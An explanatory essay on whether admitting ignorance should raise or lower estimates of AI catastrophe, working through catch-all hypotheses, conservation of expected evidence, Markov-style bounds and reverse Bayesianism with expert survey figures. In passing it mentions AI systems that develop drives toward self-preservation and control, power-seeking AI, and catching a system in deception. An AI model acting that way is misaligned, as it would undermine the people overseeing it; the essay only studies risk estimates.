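# Why admitting ignorance does not by itself raise or lower the probability of AI catastrophe

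## What is claimed when someone says that ignorance should change the estimate?

Specialists disagree widely about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will end in disaster for humanity, and both sides appeal to how little anyone can foresee. Some argue that any particular disaster is unlikely because nobody can predict where a radical new technology leads. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) takes this view in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, where he recommends "radical agnosticism". Others argue that surprises in a new technology are usually bad, so poor understanding is a reason to expect the worst. The AI safety researcher Langosco argues this in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human intelligence in all areas). The two arguments draw opposite conclusions from the same admission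 of ignorance, so they cannot both be right about the same estimate. Both may be wrong, since the admission might have no bearing on the estimate.

### The estimate in dispute

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably bad and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. People who work on the subject often call its probability p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Part of any disagreement over p(doom) may therefore be about definitions, since someone who counts more outcomes as doom will give a higher number than someone who expects the same future but counts fewer.

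The probability in question is a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. AI has never caused such a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Someone with a credence of 0.1 is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Credences in mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility must add up to 1, so anyone who gives catastrophe 0.1 has to give its absence 0.9, and an appeal to ignorance that lowers one must raise the other.

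Expert estimates differ widely. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the results of the fourth round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 replies. The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a result from a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which individual answers run up to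 100% and the middle half range from 1% to 25%, a factor of 25.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, the sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, and AI Impacts itself warns that expert opinion may be inaccurate on a risk without precedent. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked an adapted version of the question before the event, gave a median answer in the 40–60% band. The difference is probably due in large part to who chose to attend. Well-known individuals differ even more. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural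 networks, says 10–20%, though he calls any such number a wild guess.

One survey suggests that experts disagree more about what AI will be than about how much is unknown. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. In one, people see future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which its owners can switch off if it misbehaves. In the other, they see it as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Field asked respondents how far they agreed with statements, not what probabilities they would give, so the survey cannot show how much of the spread in probability estimates these two views explain. It also did not measure how complete respondents thought their own understanding was.

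### The catch-all and the formula

Suppose someone lists every way she can think of that AI development might turn out, with or without a catastrophe, and uses the list to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Her model estimate, q, is the probability of catastrophe given that possibilities she has considered decide the outcome. Her list is almost certainly incomplete, so she adds a catch-all hypothesis, with probability u, that something she has not considered decides the outcome.

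What she has failed to think of may be a new danger or a new safeguard, so the catch-all can be true without a catastrophe. It therefore needs its own rate. The catastrophe rate of the unforeseen (r) is the probability of catastrophe given that the catch-all is true.

Either the catch-all is true or it is not, so her overall credence is an average over the two cases, weighted by how likely each is. With probability 1 − u, something she has considered decides the outcome. Catastrophe then has probability q, and this case contributes (1 − u)q. With probability u, something she has not considered decides it, which contributes ur. Adding the two and regrouping the terms gives:

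P(catastrophe) = (1 − u)q + ur = q − uq + ur = q + u(r − q)

The correction is u(r − q). Its size depends on u and on the gap between r and q. Its direction depends only on whether r is above or below q, because u is never negative. Admitting more ignorance makes an existing correction larger but cannot reverse it. If r equals q, the correction is zero whatever the value of u.

Take q = 0.10 and u = 0.3, so that she gives three chances in ten to having missed whatever turns out to matter.

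| r | Considered possibilities, (1 − u)q | The unforeseen, ur | Overall credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.076 |

She admits to the same amount of ignorance in every row. If she doubled u to 0.6, her estimate would stay at 0.10 with an r of 0.10, rise to 0.28 with an r of 0.40, and fall to 0.052 with an r of 0.02.

Whether ignorance raises or lowers the estimate depends on how r compares with q, not with one half. In a post, Langosco sketches a line of reasoning whose premises are that the probability of catastrophe within one's model is 0.99, that the model is almost certainly wrong, and that almost all surprises are bad. The final estimate is still only 0.90, because various kinds of good surprise together make up about 10%. If we treat the failure of the model as the catch-all and set u close to 1, r is about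 0.90. That rate is very high, but it lowers the estimate because q was 0.99. An r of 0.05 may sound fairly safe, but it raises the estimate of anyone who started from 0.01.

The formula also limits how far ignorance by itself can move an estimate. Langosco recalls two conversations in which someone objected to a high estimate on the ground that humans are bad at predicting the future. In one, the estimate was about 10% and the objector's own figure was 0.5%; in the other, the estimate was 90% and the objector's figure was 10%. Even if the unforeseen is entirely safe (r = 0), which is the assumption most favorable to the objector, getting from 0.10 down to 0.005 requires a u of 0.95, and getting from 0.90 down to 0.10 requires a u of about 0.89. An objector who doesn't accept so large a u must think that the original q was too high. That may well be so, but the disagreement is then about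 possibilities already considered, and general remarks about the unpredictability of technology do not settle it.

### The symmetry baseline

The algebra does not determine r. The symmetry baseline is the claim that r equals q unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so that admitting ignorance leaves the estimate unchanged. The reasoning is that someone who knows only that she did not foresee a possibility has no grounds for thinking it more or less dangerous than those she has already considered.

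This is a substantive claim, not a theorem, and there are alternatives. The blogger Scott Alexander, who criticises Cowen's essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, holds that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Someone who applied that rule to the catch-all would set r at 0.5, and in the example above would move from 0.10 to 0.22. Someone who gave more weight to the fact that no invention has yet killed everyone might set r near 0 and end up at 0.07. Each of these defaults for what to believe without evidence, including the symmetry baseline, needs a defence.

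A positive reason for asymmetry is evidence or argument that r is higher than q, or that it is lower. It does not have to describe the surprise in advance, which would be impossible. In an example from Langosco's post, a programmer writing a kind of program she has seldom written before expects it to fail on the first run. She cannot name the bug, but she knows how first runs usually go. In modern aviation, people can expect an unexpected fault to do little harm, because decades of engineering and a strong safety culture mean that a single one seldom brings down an aircraft. Both expectations come from knowledge about the kind of situation. Cowen and Langosco can both be read as offering reasons of this sort for AI, and whether those reasons are good depends on facts about AI and the societies that build it.

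### Four things people call admitting ignorance

The formula applies to someone who allows for possibilities missing from her list. In actual disputes, people who say "we don't know what will happen" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own answer.

A person who says that ignorance should change the estimate may simply expect to learn more. She has already considered all the possibilities and is waiting for evidence that will distinguish between them. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is a lower bar than extinction. The median expert gave this a probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone who accepted both figures but didn't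 know how fast AI will progress could be fairly sure that her estimate will have changed by 2030. What she can predict today about the direction of that change is limited by a theorem called conservation of expected evidence, which says that her present credence must equal the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how probable she thinks each is.

Conceiving of a new possibility is different because it changes the list itself. Philosophers call this awareness growth. A commenter under Langosco's post gives the example of AutoGPT, a program that chains calls to a language model to pursue a goal in steps. The commenter writes that five years earlier, people would have called it insane to suggest that AGI might consist of text predictors joined together and thinking in English. The commenter also considers this good news, since humans can read English. Before someone thinks of such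 an idea, she cannot give it its own credence and can only reserve part of u for whatever she has missed. Once she thinks of it, it moves from the catch-all to the considered possibilities. She then has to work out how it affects q and how much of u should remain, and it is not obvious that the rules for learning from evidence cover this.

Experts may also doubt their own arguments. Even with a complete list of possibilities, they may have weighed them badly because of a false premise or a mistake in reasoning. Hinton's remark that such estimates are gut feelings expresses this kind of doubt. The same algebra applies if u stands for the probability that the argument is unsound and r for the probability of catastrophe given that it is unsound. (An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.) But these are different quantities from the earlier u and r, and different evidence bears on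 them. How often arguments of the same type have gone wrong is relevant here, while a history of surprises in technology may be of little use.

Some people decline to give a single number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group answered that far too little is known to make any estimate. This last group called the risk neither low nor high. They might hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities (say, 0.02 to 0.40) rather than a single value, or they might reject numbers for this question altogether. Either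 way, there is no single estimate to correct with the formula.

Ordinary language makes it easy to slide from this last position to a low estimate. Cowen calls existential risk from AI, the risk of extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe, a "distant possibility", and Alexander asks whether that means 33%, 5–10% or 1%. If Cowen means a figure near the bottom of that range, he has made an estimate, and he needs the same kind of support for it as someone who says 90%.

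## If you expect to learn more, can you know which way your estimate will move?

Someone who has thought of all the relevant possibilities and is only waiting for evidence to decide between them can often say which way her estimate will probably move. But she cannot coherently expect it to be higher or lower on average than it is now.

Suppose someone accepts the median figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. She ignores anything in between and gives rapid progress a probability of 0.75, so her estimate today has to be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. She already knows that her estimate will probably be higher by 2030. But rapid progress would raise it by only two points, while slow progress would lower it by six. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall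 are both 1.5 points, so the expected change is zero.

### The theorem and its proof

Let H be the hypothesis that an AI catastrophe will happen, and E a piece of evidence that she may or may not get. P(H|E) stands for the probability of H given E. If H is true, it is true either together with E or together with not-E, and never both, so the probabilities of the two combinations add up to the probability of H:

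P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The probability of a combination equals the probability of the evidence times the probability of H given that evidence. Putting this into both terms gives:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

Every probability in this equation is one she has now. To draw a conclusion about her future credences, we need an assumption about how she learns. The usual one, which philosophers call conditionalization, is that when she learns E and nothing else, her new credence in H is what P(H|E) was beforehand. P(H|E) and P(H|not-E) are then the two credences she may end up with, and P(E) and P(not-E) are her chances of ending up with each. So the right-hand side is the weighted average of her possible future credences, and it equals her credence now. The proof is the same for any number of possible results, provided that exactly one of them will occur.

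A small rearrangement shows what the theorem forbids. Since P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, P(H) equals P(H)P(E) + P(H)P(not-E). Subtracting that from both sides gives:

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]P(not-E)

Each bracket is a change in her credence, and the weighted changes sum to zero. So if E would raise her credence and she is not already certain of seeing it, not-E must lower it. The more confident she is of seeing E, the smaller the rise must be relative to the fall. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls a 2018 conversation in which someone worried about AI said, offhand, that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. That policy is incoherent. If catching an AI system in a deception would raise his estimate, a proper search that finds no deception must lower it, if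 only slightly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, coined the name "conservation of expected evidence" for a much older result that statisticians call the law of total expectation. In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence of quantities in which the average of the next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. The credences of someone who conditionalizes form a martingale when she calculates the averages with her own probabilities.

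Philosophers have also reached a version of the rule without assuming conditionalization. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. His manual for revising the forecast overnight will lead to a figure below 20% by morning, whatever data come in. One can see that his procedure is defective without waiting to find out whether it rains. Van Fraassen draws from such cases a principle he calls General Reflection, which requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold later. Anyone who conditionalizes satisfies it automatically. For people with precise credences, he derives the stronger statement that the present credence equals the expected value of the future one.

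### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem fixes only the mean of a rational person's possible future credences. If the distribution around that mean is lopsided, her credence can be far more likely to move in one direction than the other. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, therefore disputes what people often take the theorem to mean, that she can never predict the direction of her next change of mind. The usual argument for that reading is an analogy with markets, where traders who all knew that a share would probably rise would already have bid up its price. Yudkowsky once wrote on Facebook that a sane person's beliefs should follow a "random epistemic walk", and that slightly better reasoners spend their lives watching others update in predictable directions.

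In Carlsmith's simplest counterexample, someone is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the question. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise, but it can rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. She should not raise her credence in advance, because the expected change is zero.

His AI example has the same structure. He wrote it when GPT-4 was new, and he imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. If it is, her probability of doom will be 50%. If it isn't, her probability will be 10%. Her overall probability today is therefore:

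0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

So she has an 80% chance of becoming more worried, by 8 points, and a 20% chance of becoming less worried, by 32 points. Multiplied by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are each 6.4 points, so they cancel out. She would be wrong to say 50% today just because she will probably get there, since that would treat the likely news as if it had already arrived.

Carlsmith is more concerned about the opposite mistake. Someone considering GPT-6 from a distance may feel little alarm and put doom at only 20% even if the model turns out scary smart, and at 10% otherwise, which makes 18% overall. Then the model arrives, is just as capable as she thought likely, and she finds herself at 50%. Nothing about the model surprised her, so she hasn't learned anything that would justify the extra 30 points. In principle, someone could make money from the inconsistency. She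 would agree today to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom, the sale to go through only if the model is scary smart, because she expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case. When the sale goes through, she values the ticket at $50. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting on a bet about doom.)

Lewis shows that lopsided distributions are common. A question like "will this happen before that date?" produces one almost automatically if the event could happen at any time. Each uneventful day lowers the estimate slightly, while a small chance remains that news will raise it sharply. A forecaster who went straight to zero because they expected the decline would be overconfident.

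The likely direction of the next change can be predictable even without a deadline. In January 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who agreed presumably thought most of the evidence favoured him, so she would expect the next piece of news to favour him too. In Lewis's illustration, favourable news raises her estimate to 63% and unfavourable news lowers it to 54%. If she gives favourable news a two-in-three chance, the average of her possible new estimates is still 60%. Her forecasts could therefore rise in a series of small steps without her being irrational. Someone who reacts too slowly to evidence could produce the same pattern, and forecasters need results on many questions to tell the two apart.

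### Should someone with a low estimate expect to become less worried?

Lewis considers someone who puts an event at 60% and suddenly comes to know everything. Her credence would go to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4. Learning a little more takes her part of the way to knowing everything, so it should also usually raise her credence. Carlsmith agrees that people should, in general, expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. A person who puts AI catastrophe at 5% should then usually expect reassurance, such as clearer insight into how the systems work or a long run without signs of deception. If she privately expects to grow more worried year after year, her 5% may not be what she really believes.

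But Carlsmith also describes exceptions, which he got from the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose a passenger on a river boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She thinks any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her and a 90% chance of being small and survivable, so her credence in dying is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise that credence to 10%, so she expects to become more afraid even though she also expects to live.

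The example works because the passenger finds out whether there is a waterfall before she can find out how big it is. If she could hear a big waterfall from far upstream, silence would start to reassure her well before the sign was due. Some views of AI have the same structure. A person may think that artificial general intelligence will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of disaster, and that good evidence about the size of the risk will come late. She should expect her estimate to rise as the technology draws nearer, and to fall afterwards if all goes well. But the rise is limited to two points in the river example, and a passenger who jumps to 50% because no sign appeared has either noticed something else about the river or did not really believe 8% to begin with.

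Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, applies the same arithmetic to risks that seem, on a first hearing, as though they might threaten human survival. For the most plausible of these, he thinks it can be reasonable to start with a credence of around 10% that the risk is a major one. Someone with that credence should think there is roughly a 90% chance that understanding the risk much better would make her less worried. But some risks are easier to understand than others. Researchers on climate change have tested models, a record of past temperature changes and precise concepts. On misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, Garfinkel found mostly abstract arguments, loose analogies and observations of systems that would probably differ a great deal from later ones. Worry will therefore mostly fade for the risks that researchers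 can analyse and stay roughly where it started for the others.

To see why the remaining worry is coherent, give the same structure to a credence in AI catastrophe. Someone is at 10%. She thinks that real clarity about AI would, with probability 0.9, bring her down to 2%, and with probability 0.1 take her up to 82%:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.018 + 0.082 = 0.10

She will probably turn out to have been too worried, but she has no reason to lower her estimate to 2% now. Most of her 10% comes from the unlikely case in which she learns bad news, and she has no evidence yet that she isn't in that case. Garfinkel notes that his title uses "expect" in its everyday sense, not to mean a mathematical average. In the mathematical sense, she expects no change.

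In the discussion below the post, he compares the situation to two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying, and pulling the lever doesn't reveal which kind it is. One has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer to find out, but the other has no markings. She'll most likely learn that the first machine never pays, and then she should play the second, although nothing about it has changed.

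One commenter objects that 10% is far too high for a first reaction of "maybe that could be huge". For about 99% of the things that might prompt this reaction, he expects he would later lower his estimate to about 1%. Even if he became certain of the rest, his average would be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%, so his current estimate should be no higher than that. Garfinkel replies that he means only a handful of the most plausible risks, and that a starting estimate below 1% is reasonable for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. Another commenter thinks the prospect of building systems more powerful than humans might justify starting from 50%.

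The theorem cannot settle this, because people with very different estimates can all satisfy it. Suppose complete clarity would move a person's estimate of catastrophe to 0% or 100%. The chance of reassurance she should expect is then the probability she now gives to safety, which is 90% if her estimate of catastrophe is 10%, and 10% if it is 90%. The prediction that clarity will probably reassure us therefore follows from a low estimate and cannot be used as an argument for one.

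### How far a credence can be expected to rise

The theorem doesn't determine which way an estimate will move, but it does limit how likely a large increase can be. According to Carlsmith, a person should see at most a 1/x chance that her credence will ever grow x-fold. That means at most a one-half chance that it doubles and a one-tenth chance that it grows tenfold.

To prove this, let c be her present credence, which must be above zero, and let p be the probability that her credence on some later date will be at least xc. Credences cannot be negative, so the average of her possible credences on that date is at least p × xc. By the theorem, that average is c, so p × xc ≤ c, and dividing by xc gives p ≤ 1/x. This is Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages, applied to a credence.

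The proof needs one more step to cover the word "ever", because her credence might reach xc and fall back before the date in question. Suppose she writes down her credence when it first reaches xc, or at the end of the period if it never does. This number also results from learning she foresaw, so it too averages to c, and the same proof applies to it.

The limit is severe for very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone who holds that estimate can allow at most one chance in ten thousand that she will ever see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Suppose she then sees an impressive new model and begins to feel that the risk might be 1%, a 50,000-fold increase. If she had thought it more likely than not that she would see a model at least this impressive, then seeing one cannot by itself justify an estimate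 above 0.00004%. Thorstad has since called his figure too generous. He also doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense at all, an objection that the bound does not address.

The limit also applies to estimates near 100%, because it holds for the probability of safety as well as the probability of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99%, the figure Axios lists for Roman Yampolskiy, gives safety a 0.01% chance. Falling to 99% would multiply that chance by 100, so they can allow at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall that far.

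The same calculation applies to people who make their concern depend on some future signal. Carlsmith imagines someone whose estimate stays below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the case for AI catastrophe. If she thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing within some number of years, and that it would raise her estimate above 1%, then that possibility alone contributes more than 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. By her own standards, her current estimate is already too low.

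Carlsmith has applied the rule to his own estimates. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over humans at about 5%, and the probability that suitably advanced systems would be developed by then at 65%. The catastrophe requires such systems, so its probability once they exist would be 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. By the rule, he should have expected to be, on average, about 92% confident of avoiding such a catastrophe when he saw machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion. When he thought about how he would actually react, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

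The theorem showed that his expected future credence, his 65% for advanced systems and his 5% for catastrophe were inconsistent, but not which of them to change. He could have decided that advanced systems were less likely, or that his future fear would be an overreaction. Instead he decided that the 5% was too low, and a note added to the report in May 2022 puts the figure above 10%. If he kept the 65%, the implied probability of catastrophe given such systems rose to more than 15%.

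By the 1/x rule, Carlsmith should have given at most an even chance that his estimate would ever double, and it more than doubled in about a year. He says the evidence from that year may have justified so large a change, but he may also simply have been wrong in 2021, in which case he would rather say "oops" than keep a bad number for consistency. This seems right, because the theorem describes how a coherent set of credences behaves over time, and most numbers people give for AI catastrophe do not come from one. In another of his examples, someone badgered into stating the probability that the next president will be a potato says one in 10^50, and a second later says one in 10^40. She had no evidence for a ten-billion-fold increase and had simply made up both numbers.

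### When the rule does not apply

The proof assumed that her later credence will equal her present credence conditional on the evidence she gets. If she expects something else to change her mind, such as forgetting, bias or a head injury, she should not expect her future credences to average out to her present one, though her present credence may still be sound.

Memory loss is the clearest case. Van Fraassen discusses an example from William Talbott, in which a man is certain that he ate a croissant this morning but knows that in a year he will have forgotten the details and will think it unlikely that he ate one on this particular day. That should not make him less certain today. Van Fraassen tries to save his principle by suggesting that in a year the man should report no definite opinion about any single day. Even if that is the right policy, failing to follow it would not give the man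 a reason to doubt that he ate the croissant.

Expected bias is more relevant to disputes about AI. Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be a disaster, and he knows that he will believe the opposite when he hears the Sirens. Nobody would advise him to compromise between the two opinions. Critics of van Fraassen raised similar cases involving drugs and other interference, and *Reflections on reflection* (1994) mentions attacks by David Christensen and others who found the principle's consequences unpalatable. Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting the principle to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable. Van Fraassen would rather keep the principle unchanged and deny that what someone says under hypnosis or torture expresses his opinion. The two proposals lead to much the same practical advice, which is to average only over the future states of mind that one is prepared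 to trust.

People who worry about AI can disagree about whether to trust their expected future estimates, because this is a matter of judgement. Someone with a fear of flying knows that once aboard she will think a crash far more likely than she does now, and she is right to ignore this when she books. Carlsmith considers whether his own future alarm about AI might be similar, and mostly thinks not, since his future self will have seen much more. He applies the same standard to good news. If his future self might see very advanced AI and feel calmer, his present self should count that possibility too. But people can also become calmer for bad reasons. They get used to things quickly, and someone about to join an AI company might expect to worry less in a year merely because worry is awkward there. She should leave out that part of the expected change when she averages her possible future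 estimates.

A stranger failure arises when people can be wrong about what their evidence is. Some philosophers, called externalists, hold that a person can have a piece of evidence without also having the evidence that it is all she has. *Updating for Externalists* discusses Bernhard Salow's result that, if externalists are right, a person who conditionalizes can design an experiment guaranteed to raise her credence in a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The paper treats this as a reason for externalists to give up conditionalization, not as a permissible way to become more confident.

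Extinction is a special case because it removes the person who would do the updating. Van Fraassen notes that his principle does not apply to a time at which one expects to be dead. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to human extinction by 2050. In 2051 she will either be dead or know that it didn't happen, so the only credence in it she could hold then is zero. The equation still balances, because the case in which nobody is left contributes 0.10 × 1. But the credences that living people hold will not average to 10%. Survivors will see that estimates fell to zero, and because this would happen whether the early estimates were sensible or absurd, they could not conclude from the decline alone that the people who worried had been wrong.

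The proof above also requires averaging over results that she can describe beforehand, so it does not cover awareness growth. The equation does not carry over unchanged to someone whose credence is a range, because evidence can widen the range whichever way it turns out.

Where all the conditions hold, people can still begin with very different estimates. One person at 1% and another at 90% may both conditionalize on everything they learn and expect no change on average. If a critic tells the second person that she will understand AI far better in ten years, she can agree and stay at 90%, because that figure is already an average over what she may find out. To persuade her to lower it, the critic has to argue that 90% is too high given what she knows today.

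## Does the same rule hold for possibilities nobody has thought of?

Conservation of expected evidence does not cover awareness growth, which is the discovery of possibilities missing from one's list. Philosophers and economists have therefore proposed separate rules for it, and one of these rules gives a result very similar to conservation of expected evidence. But that rule does not specify how dangerous the undiscovered possibilities are, so the symmetry baseline needs a further premise.

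### Why evidence alone cannot add a hypothesis

Conditionalizing moves probability among the possibilities already on a person's list. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2016) illustrates the limits of this with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. If the kitchen takes the legally required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125, for a careless one. If the inspector started with even odds, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

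But even a careless kitchen would rarely produce five infected dishes in a row, so she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would have made all five results certain. Her hypotheses had not included contaminated strips, which in effect gave that possibility a probability of zero. No test result can raise a probability of zero, so she had to think of the possibility before the results could count in its favor.

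In a 1962 discussion, republished in 2015 as *The “catch-all” factor*, the statistician G.A. Barnard raised the general problem with Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of subjective probability. Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and Barnard thought nobody could ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data.

The usual remedy is to add a catch-all to the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all. Another philosopher, John Earman, called this "shaving off".

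The catch-all has no definite likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, and the inspector needs one for every hypothesis in order to update. She can calculate one for a careless kitchen, where each dish has a 20% chance of infection. She cannot do so for "something I haven't thought of", because it covers contaminated strips as well as countless possibilities in which the tests would have come back negative. Shimony therefore advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability, and Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave its likelihoods unspecified. The inspector can then say how many times more probable one listed hypothesis is than another, but not how probable any of them is.

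The same difficulty affects r, the catastrophe rate of the unforeseen, because r is also a probability given the catch-all. Anyone who thinks the catch-all has no definite likelihoods should doubt that r has a definite value, and without one the formula q + u(r − q) yields no number. The calculations below assume that a person can at least estimate r.

### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose someone does think of something new. The best-known rule for what to do next comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. The new possibility takes some share of the probability, and the old ones shrink to make room but keep their ratios to one another. If A and B are two incompatible old possibilities, P is her credence before the discovery and P⁺ her credence after it, then:

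P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Conditionalizing on a fact removes possibilities and preserves the probability ratios among those that remain. This rule also preserves the ratios among existing possibilities, but it applies when new ones are added.

Wenmackers and Romeijn combine it with the catch-all in what they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their inspector gives contaminated strips the prior probability she would have given them had she thought of them before the meal. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen with working strips, while the ratio between the probabilities of the two original hypotheses does not change. All her conclusions are conditional on the truth being on her current list, a limitation that Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept. Ordinary Bayesians are also guaranteed that their predictions will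 eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis if it is on their list. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that open-minded Bayesianism loses this guarantee by choosing priors after seeing the data, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of it.

Suppose the probability of AI catastrophe is 0.10, and a newly conceived possibility takes 0.10 of the total probability. Under the rule, the old possibilities shrink to nine-tenths of their former probability, so the old routes to catastrophe fall from 0.10 to 0.09. The probability of catastrophe then rises to 0.19 (0.09 + 0.10) if the new possibility is catastrophic, and falls to 0.09 if it is safe.

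Let f be the chance she gave, before the discovery, to its being catastrophic. The total she should have expected is:

f × 0.19 + (1 − f) × 0.09 = 0.09 + 0.10f

This equals 0.10 exactly when f is 0.10, meaning one new possibility in ten is catastrophic, the rate she already believed. If she thought half of the new possibilities would be catastrophic, her expected total would be 0.14, and if she thought none would be, it would be 0.09.

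The one in ten is a share of probability. It equals the fraction of new ideas that are dangerous only if dangerous and safe discoveries are equally plausible on average. Suppose instead that dangerous discoveries take 0.20 of the probability and safe ones take 0.10. A dangerous discovery then changes the total from 0.10 to 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28, and a safe one changes it to 0.09. If one discovery in ten is dangerous, the expected total is 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.109, which is higher than the original 0.10. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine these shares. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) stress that it leaves the revised probabilities partly open, and they add an assumption to narrow them down.

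### When a discovery changes the old odds

Sometimes a new possibility bears on the old ones, and then the ratios between the old ones' probabilities ought to change. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Then another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This gives him a new explanation, but it also makes an affair less probable relative to an old alternative, that the two are simply good friends. Similarly, after Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists changed their relative confidence in claims about the speed of light that they had considered long before.

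Dividing up an old possibility can have the same effect. In another of their examples, someone expects a French or German film and wonders whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the difficulty of the language matters too. She thinks the cinema's owner would choose a film in simple language, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

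For AI, this means that the 0.09 in the calculation is not guaranteed. Suppose someone thinks of a way to monitor AI systems that she had never considered. She gives this new safe outcome a probability of 0.10, but she may also decide that developers would catch some of the failures she already feared. If her probability for those failures falls from 0.10 to 0.05, her total probability of catastrophe is 0.05. Thinking of a new kind of attack could just as easily raise her estimate of the old dangers.

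Defenders of the rule have two replies. The first is that the old hypotheses have changed their meaning. This fits the food inspector quite well, since "the kitchen is careless" had tacitly meant "the kitchen is careless and the strips work", and the ratio between the two original hypotheses stays the same only if they are read that way. If contaminated strips tell her nothing about the kitchen, her credence that it is careless, whatever the state of the strips, drops from near certainty to about one half. The second reply divides the event into two steps. She first becomes aware of the possibility, which leaves the ratios alone, and then learns something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reject both replies as ad hoc. They argue that almost any counterexample could be explained away as a change of meaning, and that nothing happens between the two steps to explain the extra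 learning.

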